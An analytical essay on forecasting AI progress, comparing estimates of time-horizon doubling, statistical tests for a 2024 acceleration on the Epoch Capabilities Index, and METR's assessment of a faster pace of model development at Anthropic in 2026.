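Their estimates of the growth rate were much closer. Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss's doubling time was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, and METR's 131 days is also 4.3 months. On this trend, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month of work in February 2029, and the marginal one reaches it 20 months later, in October 2030. For 125 years of work, the dates are December 2032 and August 2034, also 20 months apart, because the two definitions give parallel lines. Twenty months is 4.7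 doublings, a factor of about 25, which is close to the ratio of 110 minutes to 5 minutes.

Moss summarizes the effect on timelines as no more than about a year. That is roughly right for the accelerating growth curves Moss also fitted, where the delay is 10 to 14 months, but too low for steady growth. Even then, the date changes little for a 25-fold change in level. But the lines are parallel partly because Moss used a single figure for the spread of difficulty at every task length, so the gap between the definitions could not change as horizons grew. A business deciding what to delegate today also needs to know the level itself, and the disputed estimates range from a few minutes to almost two hours.

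An even larger disagreement about level appears in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The post defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one, instead of using a fixed success rate. People also fail more as tasks get longer, so the two curves can be almost parallel, and a slight change in either moves the crossing point enormously. If properly motivated people did about twice as well as the people METR tested on its longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, but the projected date for human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

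### Errors that change the slope

An error that adds the same number of minutes to every task does not cancel out of the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. For 2024 models, they measured a doubling time of about 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggested that these estimates might understate the time an outside contractor would need, especially on the easier tasks.

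The choice of whose completion times to use can change the estimated growth rate by almost a factor of two, even when all the times are measured correctly. Suppose two problems take an engineer who knows the code 5 minutes and 2 hours, a ratio of 24, or 4.6 doublings. A newcomer who needs an extra 20 minutes for each takes 25 and 140 minutes, which is only 2.5 doublings. If models advance from the easier problem to the harder one in a year, the doubling time is 80 days using the engineer's times and 147 days using the newcomer's.

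ErnestScribbler suggests another bias, that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. The public data are not enough to test this. Suppose a task that took METR's people time t would take a typical professional c · tᵃ, where c and a are constants. Every horizon h then becomes c · hᵃ, and its logarithm becomes log c + a · log h. The constant c drops out of the slope as before, but the slope is multiplied by a.

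One minute to 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) is ten doublings. If the people METR timed were typical on the shortest tasks and twice as fast as typical on the longest, with the gap growing evenly in between, the true range would be 11 doublings. Then a would be 1.1, and a doubling time of 207 days would become 188. If they were four times as fast on the longest tasks, the doubling time would be about 173 days. If hourly pay instead led people to take twice as long on the longest tasks and had no effect on the shortest, it would be 230 days. Over a range this wide, even a fourfold bias on the longest tasks changes the doubling time by less than a fifth.

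Bias in the task lengths affects the recent rate more, because that rate depends on a narrower range of lengths. If the same twofold bias developed entirely between one hour and 17 hours, the true increase would be five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be 71 days instead of 89. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, and the rest were estimates. Consistently underestimating or overestimating the length of long tasks would therefore affect the results for the newest models most.

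Some errors depend on a model's release date rather than on task length. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting its regularisation mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less, so the mistake had made the trend line too steep. Memorisation could have the same effect. Witkin matched 35 of the task families in METR's suite to a published list of contamination risks and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions. Newer models may have seen more of these solutions in training, but Witkin does not measure whether they have.

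Similar trends on other benchmarks would be reassuring if those benchmarks had different flaws from METR's. In a reply to readers at Transformer, Witkin argued that the flaws are largely the same, since annotators guess many of the task lengths and AI companies train their models to do well on all of these tests. This is a serious objection, because an error that grows with time on every benchmark would produce similar but wrong growth rates. But it does not show that such an error exists, or whether it would lengthen or shorten the estimated doubling time.

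Drew Nguyen and William Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere. A model whose ability improves at a constant pace will therefore pass through that range quickly, and its doubling time will shorten and then lengthen again. The leading models crossed most of the flat range in the 21 months between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o1, in December 2024.

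## The view that progress sped up once, in 2024

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which does not use human completion times, also sped up during the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. People who think progress sped up once and then held steady expect the ECI to keep rising in a straight line, and time horizons to keep doubling at a fixed interval that is shorter than it was before 2024.

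### Fitting a line that bends

The simplest description of such a change is a line that bends once:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is the date and τ is the breakpoint, the date of the bend. The last term is zero up to τ, so the rate is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. For any given τ, least squares finds a, b and c. To estimate τ, the analyst repeats the fit for many possible dates and keeps the date whose fit has the smallest sum of squared errors.

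Here are two invented series to try it on:

| Years from the start | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles at year 1.5 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 128 | 136 |
| One jump of 4 points after year 1.5 | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 124 | 128 |

In the upper series, the rate rises from 8 to 16 points a year. A straight line through the seven scores is typically off by about 2 points, while a line that bends at year 1.5 fits them exactly. But a line that bends at year 1 or year 2 is typically off by only 1 point. If the scores themselves are uncertain by a point or so, an analyst can see that the pace rose but can't date the change to within half a year.

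A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) correct for this by adding a penalty for each extra parameter, and the model with the lower total is preferred.

### The breakpoint of April 2024

In November 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' scores on their capability scale. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with scores rising 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as fast. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the rate at least doubled, so this change narrowly missed their threshold. By their formula for converting capability scores into time horizons, the two rates correspond to time horizons doubling about every 195 days before the bend and every 100 days after.

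Epoch AI then repeated the exercise on the ECI, with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted the line to only the 17 models that set a record. The analysts tried 5,000 dates for the change in speed, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a rate of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

Adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which means it removed roughly 40% of the straight line's squared error. Epoch AI converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who started with even odds should now favour the bent line by 5.7 to 1. This is moderate evidence, and the figure is probably slightly too high, because searching over 5,000 dates gives the bent line more freedom than the penalty accounts for. Across 2,000 resampled versions of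 the data, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% and the lower BIC in about 80%.

From the same resampling, the 90% interval for the later rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the 90% interval for the breakpoint was March 2023 to August 2024. So the data support a rise in pace but don't determine its size or date very well.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the early scores. GPT-4's 90% interval on the ECI ran from 114.6 to 132.7, which is equivalent to more than two years of progress at the old rate. In its newsletter, Epoch AI advised caution with any score from before 2023, although the conclusions changed little when the analysts left those models out.

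The two analyses agree closely when converted to the same units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so rates of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year are about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. Because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results and nearly the same method, their agreement is a check on the calculation but adds little new evidence about AI.

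METR's time horizons come from a separate set of tests. Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to them and also found a speed-up, but it was smaller (40%) and came later, in October 2024.

### Eight curves on four measures

A single bend is not the only alternative to a constant rate. The pace could also have been rising all along, in which case a bent line would still beat a straight one and its breakpoint would mean nothing in particular. Epoch AI's first analysis did not test this. Its study of 16 April 2026 did, by comparing eight curves:

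| Curve | Formula | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
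| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result.

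Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. It built the mathematics index with an item response model from several sets of problems, including FrontierMath. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools.

To choose between the curves, the analysts used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts scores later than those it was fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the scores from the following months. They then added the next observation, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this until the end of the series. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months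 after each cutoff.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line fit the data since 2023 clearly worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The best fit across the three used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

The study's support for a *single* change is weaker. On each of the three measures, several of the curves with a steadily rising rate predicted almost as well as the split, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The curves agree about the past two or three years and diverge afterwards. The study had little evidence to distinguish them, because there were about a dozen ECI records after the first cutoff and the six-month windows overlapped.

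The analysts also had the benefit of hindsight when they separated reasoning models from the others in 2026, because they already knew that o1 and its successors had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 could have drawn a quadratic but had no reasoning models to put on a second line.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models may have kept improving at the same pace on WeirdML because recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such a restricted setting. Or WeirdML may be unable to reveal a change, because it has only about a year of scores from before the first reasoning models, which is too little to estimate the earlier rate well.

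### Telling a jump from a change of slope

The lower of the two invented series rises at a constant 8 points a year, apart from a single jump of 4 points. Its first five scores match those of the upper series, and a bent line fits all seven quite well. The best-fitting bent line steepens from 8 to 10.4 points a year at year 1, with a typical error of 0.8 points. An analyst who considered only bent lines would therefore report a 30% acceleration, starting at least six months before the jump.

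Fitting separate lines to the two groups of models avoids this mistake because the lines don't have to meet. A jump puts the new line above the old one by a fixed amount, while a steeper slope makes the gap grow. Developers also released models from both groups for several months, so the lines overlap in time and are easier to compare.

Epoch AI published both fitted lines for the ECI in an update based on data from 1 September 2026. The non-reasoning line is fitted to ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line is fitted to 13, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year.

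| Date | Reasoning line | Non-reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.8 | 135.6 | 8.3 |

The first gap is the jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The gap then grew by 3.6 points in five and a half months because the slopes differ. The reasoning line reached 162 points by June 2026, whereas with the jump alone it would have reached about 148.

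The change of slope is much better established than the jump. The 13 reasoning models all lie within 2.2 points of their line, so scatter cannot account for a difference of almost 14. Scatter could produce the jump, because Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record in mid-September 2024 ran from about 127 to 138, which includes the starting point of the reasoning line. There is also little data for a direct comparison, since only two of the record-setting reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, came out before GPT-4.5. Epoch AI counts every new model after that as a reasoning model, so these data cannot show how fast non-reasoning models would have kept improving.

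The two lines may also explain why fitting a bent line dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other line in about February 2024. A bent line cannot jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the right height later. On this reading, the change came in September, and the April date is a side effect of fitting a bent line.

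Another possibility is that progress in non-reasoning models had already sped up. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5), then 11 points by the release of GPT-4.5 a year later (137.6). A line with a slope of 6 points per year fits neither year well. Taken at face value, these scores put the change in early 2024, before the first reasoning model.

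But almost all of that contrast depends on GPT-4's first score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.9. Measured from that version, the rate up to Claude 3 Opus was 6.4 points a year, still slower than the rate in the second year.

The cause is also hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI notes, several changes arrived within a few months of each other: developers used more computing power when models answered questions, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. A model can have one of these features without the others, so dividing models into two groups only roughly follows the changes that might matter.

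The reasoning records went from 2.2 points below the line in October 2025 to half a point above it in June 2026, which could be ordinary scatter or the start of a second speed-up. By mid-August, no later model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5. If Epoch AI's line continues, a model that sets a record on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% range from 166 to 176.

*Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also separates base capabilities from reasoning capabilities, but it rejects exponential growth. It argues that an S-shaped curve fitted to METR's data has already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. If reasoning added a temporary boost of this kind, the faster progress since 2024 would slow as developers used up the gains from the new training methods. The ECI shows no such slowdown up to June 2026, though a straight line and the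 middle of an S-curve look much the same over 21 months.

### How soon such a change becomes visible

The 2024 change took some time to establish. Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues published their breakpoint in November 2025, 19 months after the breakpoint's date. Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method could have detected a change, using simulated data in which they knew when progress sped up.

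In a typical setting, the researchers generated 600 models spread over ten years. The models' capabilities rose along a line that suddenly became steeper, with some random scatter, while the difficulty of 30 benchmarks rose at a constant rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimated the capabilities from the remaining scores alone, fitted a bent line to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one.

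With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

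Two to three months is probably too optimistic for real data. The simulated models all lie close to one trend, so 600 models in ten years give about 15 useful new ones every three months. In the real ECI data, only 17 models set a new record in four years, or about one every three months.

The first reasoning models show how hard it would have been to detect a speedup at the time. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, its score of 136.6 was inside the 90% range that Epoch AI gives for an ordinary new record at that date. The first record clearly above the range was o1's 142.7 in December, when the upper limit was about 139. A forecaster at the time would have had less to go on, because Epoch AI calculated the range using models that came out later. One model above the range could also equally have been a one-time jump with no change in the rate of progress. If the faster rate adds 8 points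 a year, a jump followed by faster progress is only 2 points above a jump alone after three months, which is within the scatter.

False alarms are the more serious weakness of early detection. Ho and colleagues also simulated data with no acceleration, and their method still detected one in 38% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably because the method uses whichever breakpoint fits best. When that date is near the end of the series, the later slope is estimated from only a few models and can be twice the earlier one by chance.

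Bayes' theorem shows how little one alarm is worth. Assume that there is a 10% chance that the pace doubled during the period under observation, and that the method would detect 90% of such doublings. Both figures are assumptions made for this example. With the average false-alarm rate of 38%, the probability that the pace really doubled, given an alarm, is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 0.21

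The alarm raises the probability of a speedup from 10% to 21%, so the alarm is still nearly four times as likely to be false as true. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, the probability would rise to 42%, and with a rate of 54%, it would rise to 16%. If the initial probability were 50%, the alarm would raise it to 70%. Better detection would hardly help, because constant progress sets off the alarm so often that even a method that detected every doubling would multiply the odds by only 2.6.

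Under the same assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative. It lowers the probability of a real doubling from 10% to just under 2%, because the method would rarely miss one. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using it. They call their detection method ad hoc and suggest that established techniques for monitoring a series over time would produce fewer false alarms.

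A second alarm from the same series a month later would add little evidence, because it would depend on almost the same scores. The many scores that followed are better evidence of whether progress sped up in 2024.

### The overlap in coding and mathematics

The three measures that sped up overlap in what they test. METR's tasks are mostly software work. The ECI includes several coding benchmarks, and both it and the mathematics index use problems from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of an American mathematics competition. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself for the paper by Ho and colleagues, three were in mathematics, one in coding and one in science. A speed-up confined to coding and mathematics could therefore show up in all three measures, so their agreement should not count as three independent confirmations.

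There is good reason to suspect such a speed-up, because a computer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. This makes programming and mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. Companies have also deliberately worked to improve their models in both. Epoch AI makes this point about its own results and warns that the acceleration may be less general than the headline figures suggest, since progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

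The ECI has the advantage of covering a much wider range of tasks than METR does. The 38 benchmarks in the original paper included video questions, creative writing and identifying places from photographs, and one capability score per model predicted most results fairly well. However, some of the broader benchmarks, such as the older tests of common sense, became so easy that they no longer separate the best models, so they are of little use for measuring progress after 2024. Ho and colleagues thought their collection was probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning.

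They tested whether their estimates depended on a few benchmarks by re-estimating the rate 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This supports the average rate over the whole period, but it doesn't test the change in 2024, because a random selection from a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean towards mathematics too.

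Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies had simply trained for the tests. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks for which AI companies had published scores and once from the rest. The first estimate was higher by an average of 0.12 units, or less than three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. So there was no clear sign that companies had inflated the index by concentrating on the benchmarks they report. But the unreported benchmarks also included coding tasks, so a general improvement in coding would have raised both estimates.

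A direct test would look for the same breakpoint in subjects where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI would like to add such benchmarks, but few benchmarks of any kind cover models from 2023 to the newest. WeirdML, the one measure without a speed-up, can't serve as this test because it also consists of coding tasks that a computer can score. If its steady rate is real, ease of checking was not enough to produce the acceleration, which may be limited to the kinds of coding and mathematics that developers train their models for.

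## The view that progress has sped up again since late 2025

Most of the evidence for a second speed-up, starting around October 2025, comes from inside one company, Anthropic, whereas the 2024 speed-up is visible in scores that anyone can download. In the main document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. If other developers have sped up too, straight lines fitted to the scores from 2024 and 2025 will predict dates that are too late for most future score levels.

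### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR's list of what it saw, which thezvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, the amount of code written and internal estimates of the gains from better algorithms. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

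METR measured the pace on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes the AECI as a modified copy of Epoch AI's program. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link the two collections, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with an ECI score. A ratio of two AECI rates can be used without that comparison, because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the ratio.

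METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer statement from the report, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

METR's overall judgement, which is slightly different, is that progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range has no confidence level because it comes from people weighing the benchmark trend together with interviews and other internal data. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most but not all of the METR staff on the project shared the judgement.

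An error in the earlier rate can raise the ratio more than it can lower it. Suppose the later rate is exactly 19 points a year and the earlier one is 10, give or take 2.5. The ratio is then 1.9, but it could be as low as 19/12.5 = 1.5 or as high as 19/7.5 = 2.5. METR's interval also extends further above its estimate than below it.

A hypothetical example shows how many scores such an estimate needs. Suppose there are eight models in the 19-month baseline period, when scores rise 10 points a year, and eight more in the following year, when they rise 19 points a year. Suppose also that each score is typically one point off its trend. The standard errors of the two rates are then about 0.8 and 1.2 points a year, or 8% and 6%. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.9, with a standard error of about 10% and a 95% range of about 1.6 to 2.3. METR's range is wider, but it also comfortably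 excludes a constant pace, which would be a ratio of 1.

The choice of method leaves more room for doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis methods, and a ratio of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration. Analysts who choose the date of a break after seeing the scores also tend to find too many breaks. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, for example, the false-alarm rate was 38%.

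### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Shortly before, Anthropic had published a lower acceleration figure of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that comes with a new model) for Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure differs because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An earlier card, for Opus 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The later estimates draw on more models, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks doesn't mean that the pace itself went up by a quarter.

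The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, so they are at the very end of the series, where a score has the most influence on the slope.

A few scores slightly above the trend can move the estimate this far. Suppose scores rose 10 points a year before October 2025, and four public models released over the next ten months lie exactly on a line that rises from there at 17 points a year. Suppose also that three internal models from the last three months score 2.4, 2.7 and 3 points above that line. Refitting the line to all seven models raises its slope to 19 points a year, and the ratio of the new rate to the old one rises from 1.7 to 1.9.

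The comparison is fair only if the analyst dates old and new models in the same way. Analysts usually plot public models on such charts by release date, which can be months after training ends, but an unreleased model has no release date. If Anthropic used to release models two months after training them, and the analyst plots the internal models at the end of training, the internal models appear two months too early. At 17 points a year, this error makes their scores look 2.8 points too high for their date, which is about the size of the excess in the example. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid the problem.

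Including internal models also changes what the series measures. Customers benefit only from what a company releases, so the public series measures the pace they experience. A company's research speed, and the risk from models it uses internally, depend on its best model, released or not.

### Slow baselines and catching up

METR says one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually low. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani mention the related possibility that Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would mean the old models were better than their recorded scores.

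An error of this kind distorts the comparison most when it affects the model at the boundary between the two periods. In the invented series, scores rise by about 16 points during the 19-month baseline period and by 19 in the year after. If the model at the boundary was really 3 points better than its score, the earlier gain becomes 19 points, or 12 a year, and the later gain shrinks to 16. Correcting this error lowers the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one from 1.9 to about 1.35. Fitting a straight line to many models reduces the effect of an error in any one score, but not the effect of an error shared by all the models near the boundary.

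METR's choice of dates partly answers this objection. Its baseline period begins in March 2024, a month before the breakpoint that Epoch AI found in its own index, so METR was not comparing the past year with the slow progress of 2022 and 2023. The true baseline rate would also have to be 1.9 times the measured one to remove the acceleration completely. But if it were only 1.25 times the measured one, the ratio of the recent rate to the baseline rate would fall to 1.5.

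Other developers' models can be used to check whether Anthropic's baseline was slow. When METR included them, the ratio fell to 1.4. If the later rate was the same in both calculations, the baseline rate for all developers was 1.36 times Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.4 the better estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then exaggerate their models' ability, and the lower ratio could come partly from Anthropic's models making up more of the recent data. There is no public evidence to show which explanation is right. The 1.4 figure also depends on the sparse link between Anthropic's benchmarks and Epoch AI's. Comparing Anthropic only with its own past probably relies on that link much less.

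In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam accepts that Anthropic accelerated but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its competitors. A developer behind the frontier can copy methods that others have shown to work, and its improvement should slow once it has caught up.

However, a company can gain only as much from catching up as it was behind. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 comparison, less than five months of progress separated the leading companies. Suppose Anthropic was five months behind the frontier in October 2025 and level with it a year later, while the frontier kept its old pace. Anthropic would have made 17 months of progress in 12, a ratio of 1.4. METR's estimate corresponds to almost 23 months of progress in the same 12 months. On these assumptions, catching up explains a little under half of the acceleration. It could explain more only if Anthropic had started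 further behind or had been losing ground during the baseline period.

Scores of the best public models give some support to a smaller speed-up. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the record models went from 2.2 points below it in October 2025 to half a point above it in June 2026. They gained about 12 points in eight months, or 18 a year, which is 1.3 times the slope of the line. But this calculation uses only the two ends of a short series, and scatter of a point or two in each could account for most of the difference. In its April study, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models, and so to the earlier speed-up.

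The frontier can also speed up when no developer does. In the invented example at the start, developer A improved by 8 points a year and developer B by 12, and they reached the same level in July 2026. Until then A had the best model, so the frontier rose by 8 points a year. From then on B has the best model, so the frontier rises by 12. An observer would record a 50% acceleration, although both developers had kept a constant pace.

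In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. This source of acceleration runs out once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total. The same would be true of the frontier if Anthropic had taken it over.

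METR's finding therefore supports a claim about Anthropic more strongly than one about AI as a whole. The evidence for the whole field is a ratio of 1.3 or 1.4, and the objections about scatter and benchmark tuning are unresolved.

### A single jump at Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was far ahead of the company's previous models. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, forecastingaifutures converted the increase in index score into about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6. That would raise the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 87, with one doubling every three weeks, or four times the normal pace. METR's rate for the whole year is less than half that, so the gap between these two models is a poor guide to the pace of progress in general.

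A jump can still make a fitted rate look high for a long time. Suppose Anthropic gained eight months of progress in those two months and kept to its old pace for the other ten months of the year. It would have made 18 months of progress in 12, a ratio of 1.5. A straight line fitted to the year would exaggerate this further. With models at even intervals and a jump of size J halfway through a window of length T, least squares adds

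1.5 · J/T

to the slope. The extra progress here is six months' worth in a window of twelve, so the fitted ratio comes to 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. A line that has to start from the end of the old trend would give about 1.6. A single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, is therefore enough to produce something like the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

The unreleased models also help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If there was only a jump, scores in the invented series would go back to rising 10 points a year. Under dprkay's mixture of a jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep, they would rise about 16 points a year. The two predictions differ by only 1.6 points three months after Mythos and by 3.2 points after six months. Anthropic finished training Model 4 about six months after announcing Mythos Preview, so it is the first model for which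 the difference should be much larger than a scatter of one point. thezvi reads the internal scores as ruling out a jump with no change in rate.

Three models are too few to support a claim that strong. They cover only about three months, and with one point of scatter the slope through them would be uncertain by about 6 points a year, more than half the old rate. Their scores put Anthropic above the level that a single jump at Mythos predicts, but they aren't enough to tell whether it got there by a steady climb or by a second jump in the summer. This may matter little for a forecast, because a company whose jumps come more often is improving faster on average, but it does mean the series contains very few independent events from which to estimate the new pace.

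### What the redactions leave to trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and did so extensively. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. A table in the public version describes in general terms what is missing, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

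Naam calls this irresponsible, and contrasts it with the data OpenAI has released about its own use of AI. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

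The second reason is a real difficulty if the speed of progress is itself the danger, but it applies better to some of the missing material than to the rest. A description of a more efficient training method could help a competitor. It is less obvious how a table of model dates and index scores would, and outsiders could use such a table to test how the models were dated, the choice of October 2025, and the effect of leaving out Mythos.

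Other features of the study affect how much trust it deserves. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it was not trying to confirm a view it already held. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

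Brinsa gives an example of how much a public report can leave out. Anthropic wrote in the report it published in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to a factor of 2.

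### A faster pace or a rising one

METR estimated a single rate of progress for the year since October 2025. That estimate can't show whether the pace increased once and then held steady, as it seems to have done after 2024, or was still increasing in October 2026. Capabilities would have risen quickly in either case.

If progress held steady at 1.9 times the old pace, the next two years would bring 3.8 years of progress by the old standard. If the pace multiplied by 1.9 again in each of those years, they would bring about 10.5. One year of scores can hardly distinguish these cases. In the invented series, the rate for the whole year has an error of 1.2 points a year, but the difference between the rates of its two halves has an error four times as large, or about 5. The analyst would only just notice a rise from 14 points a year in the first half to 24 in the second.

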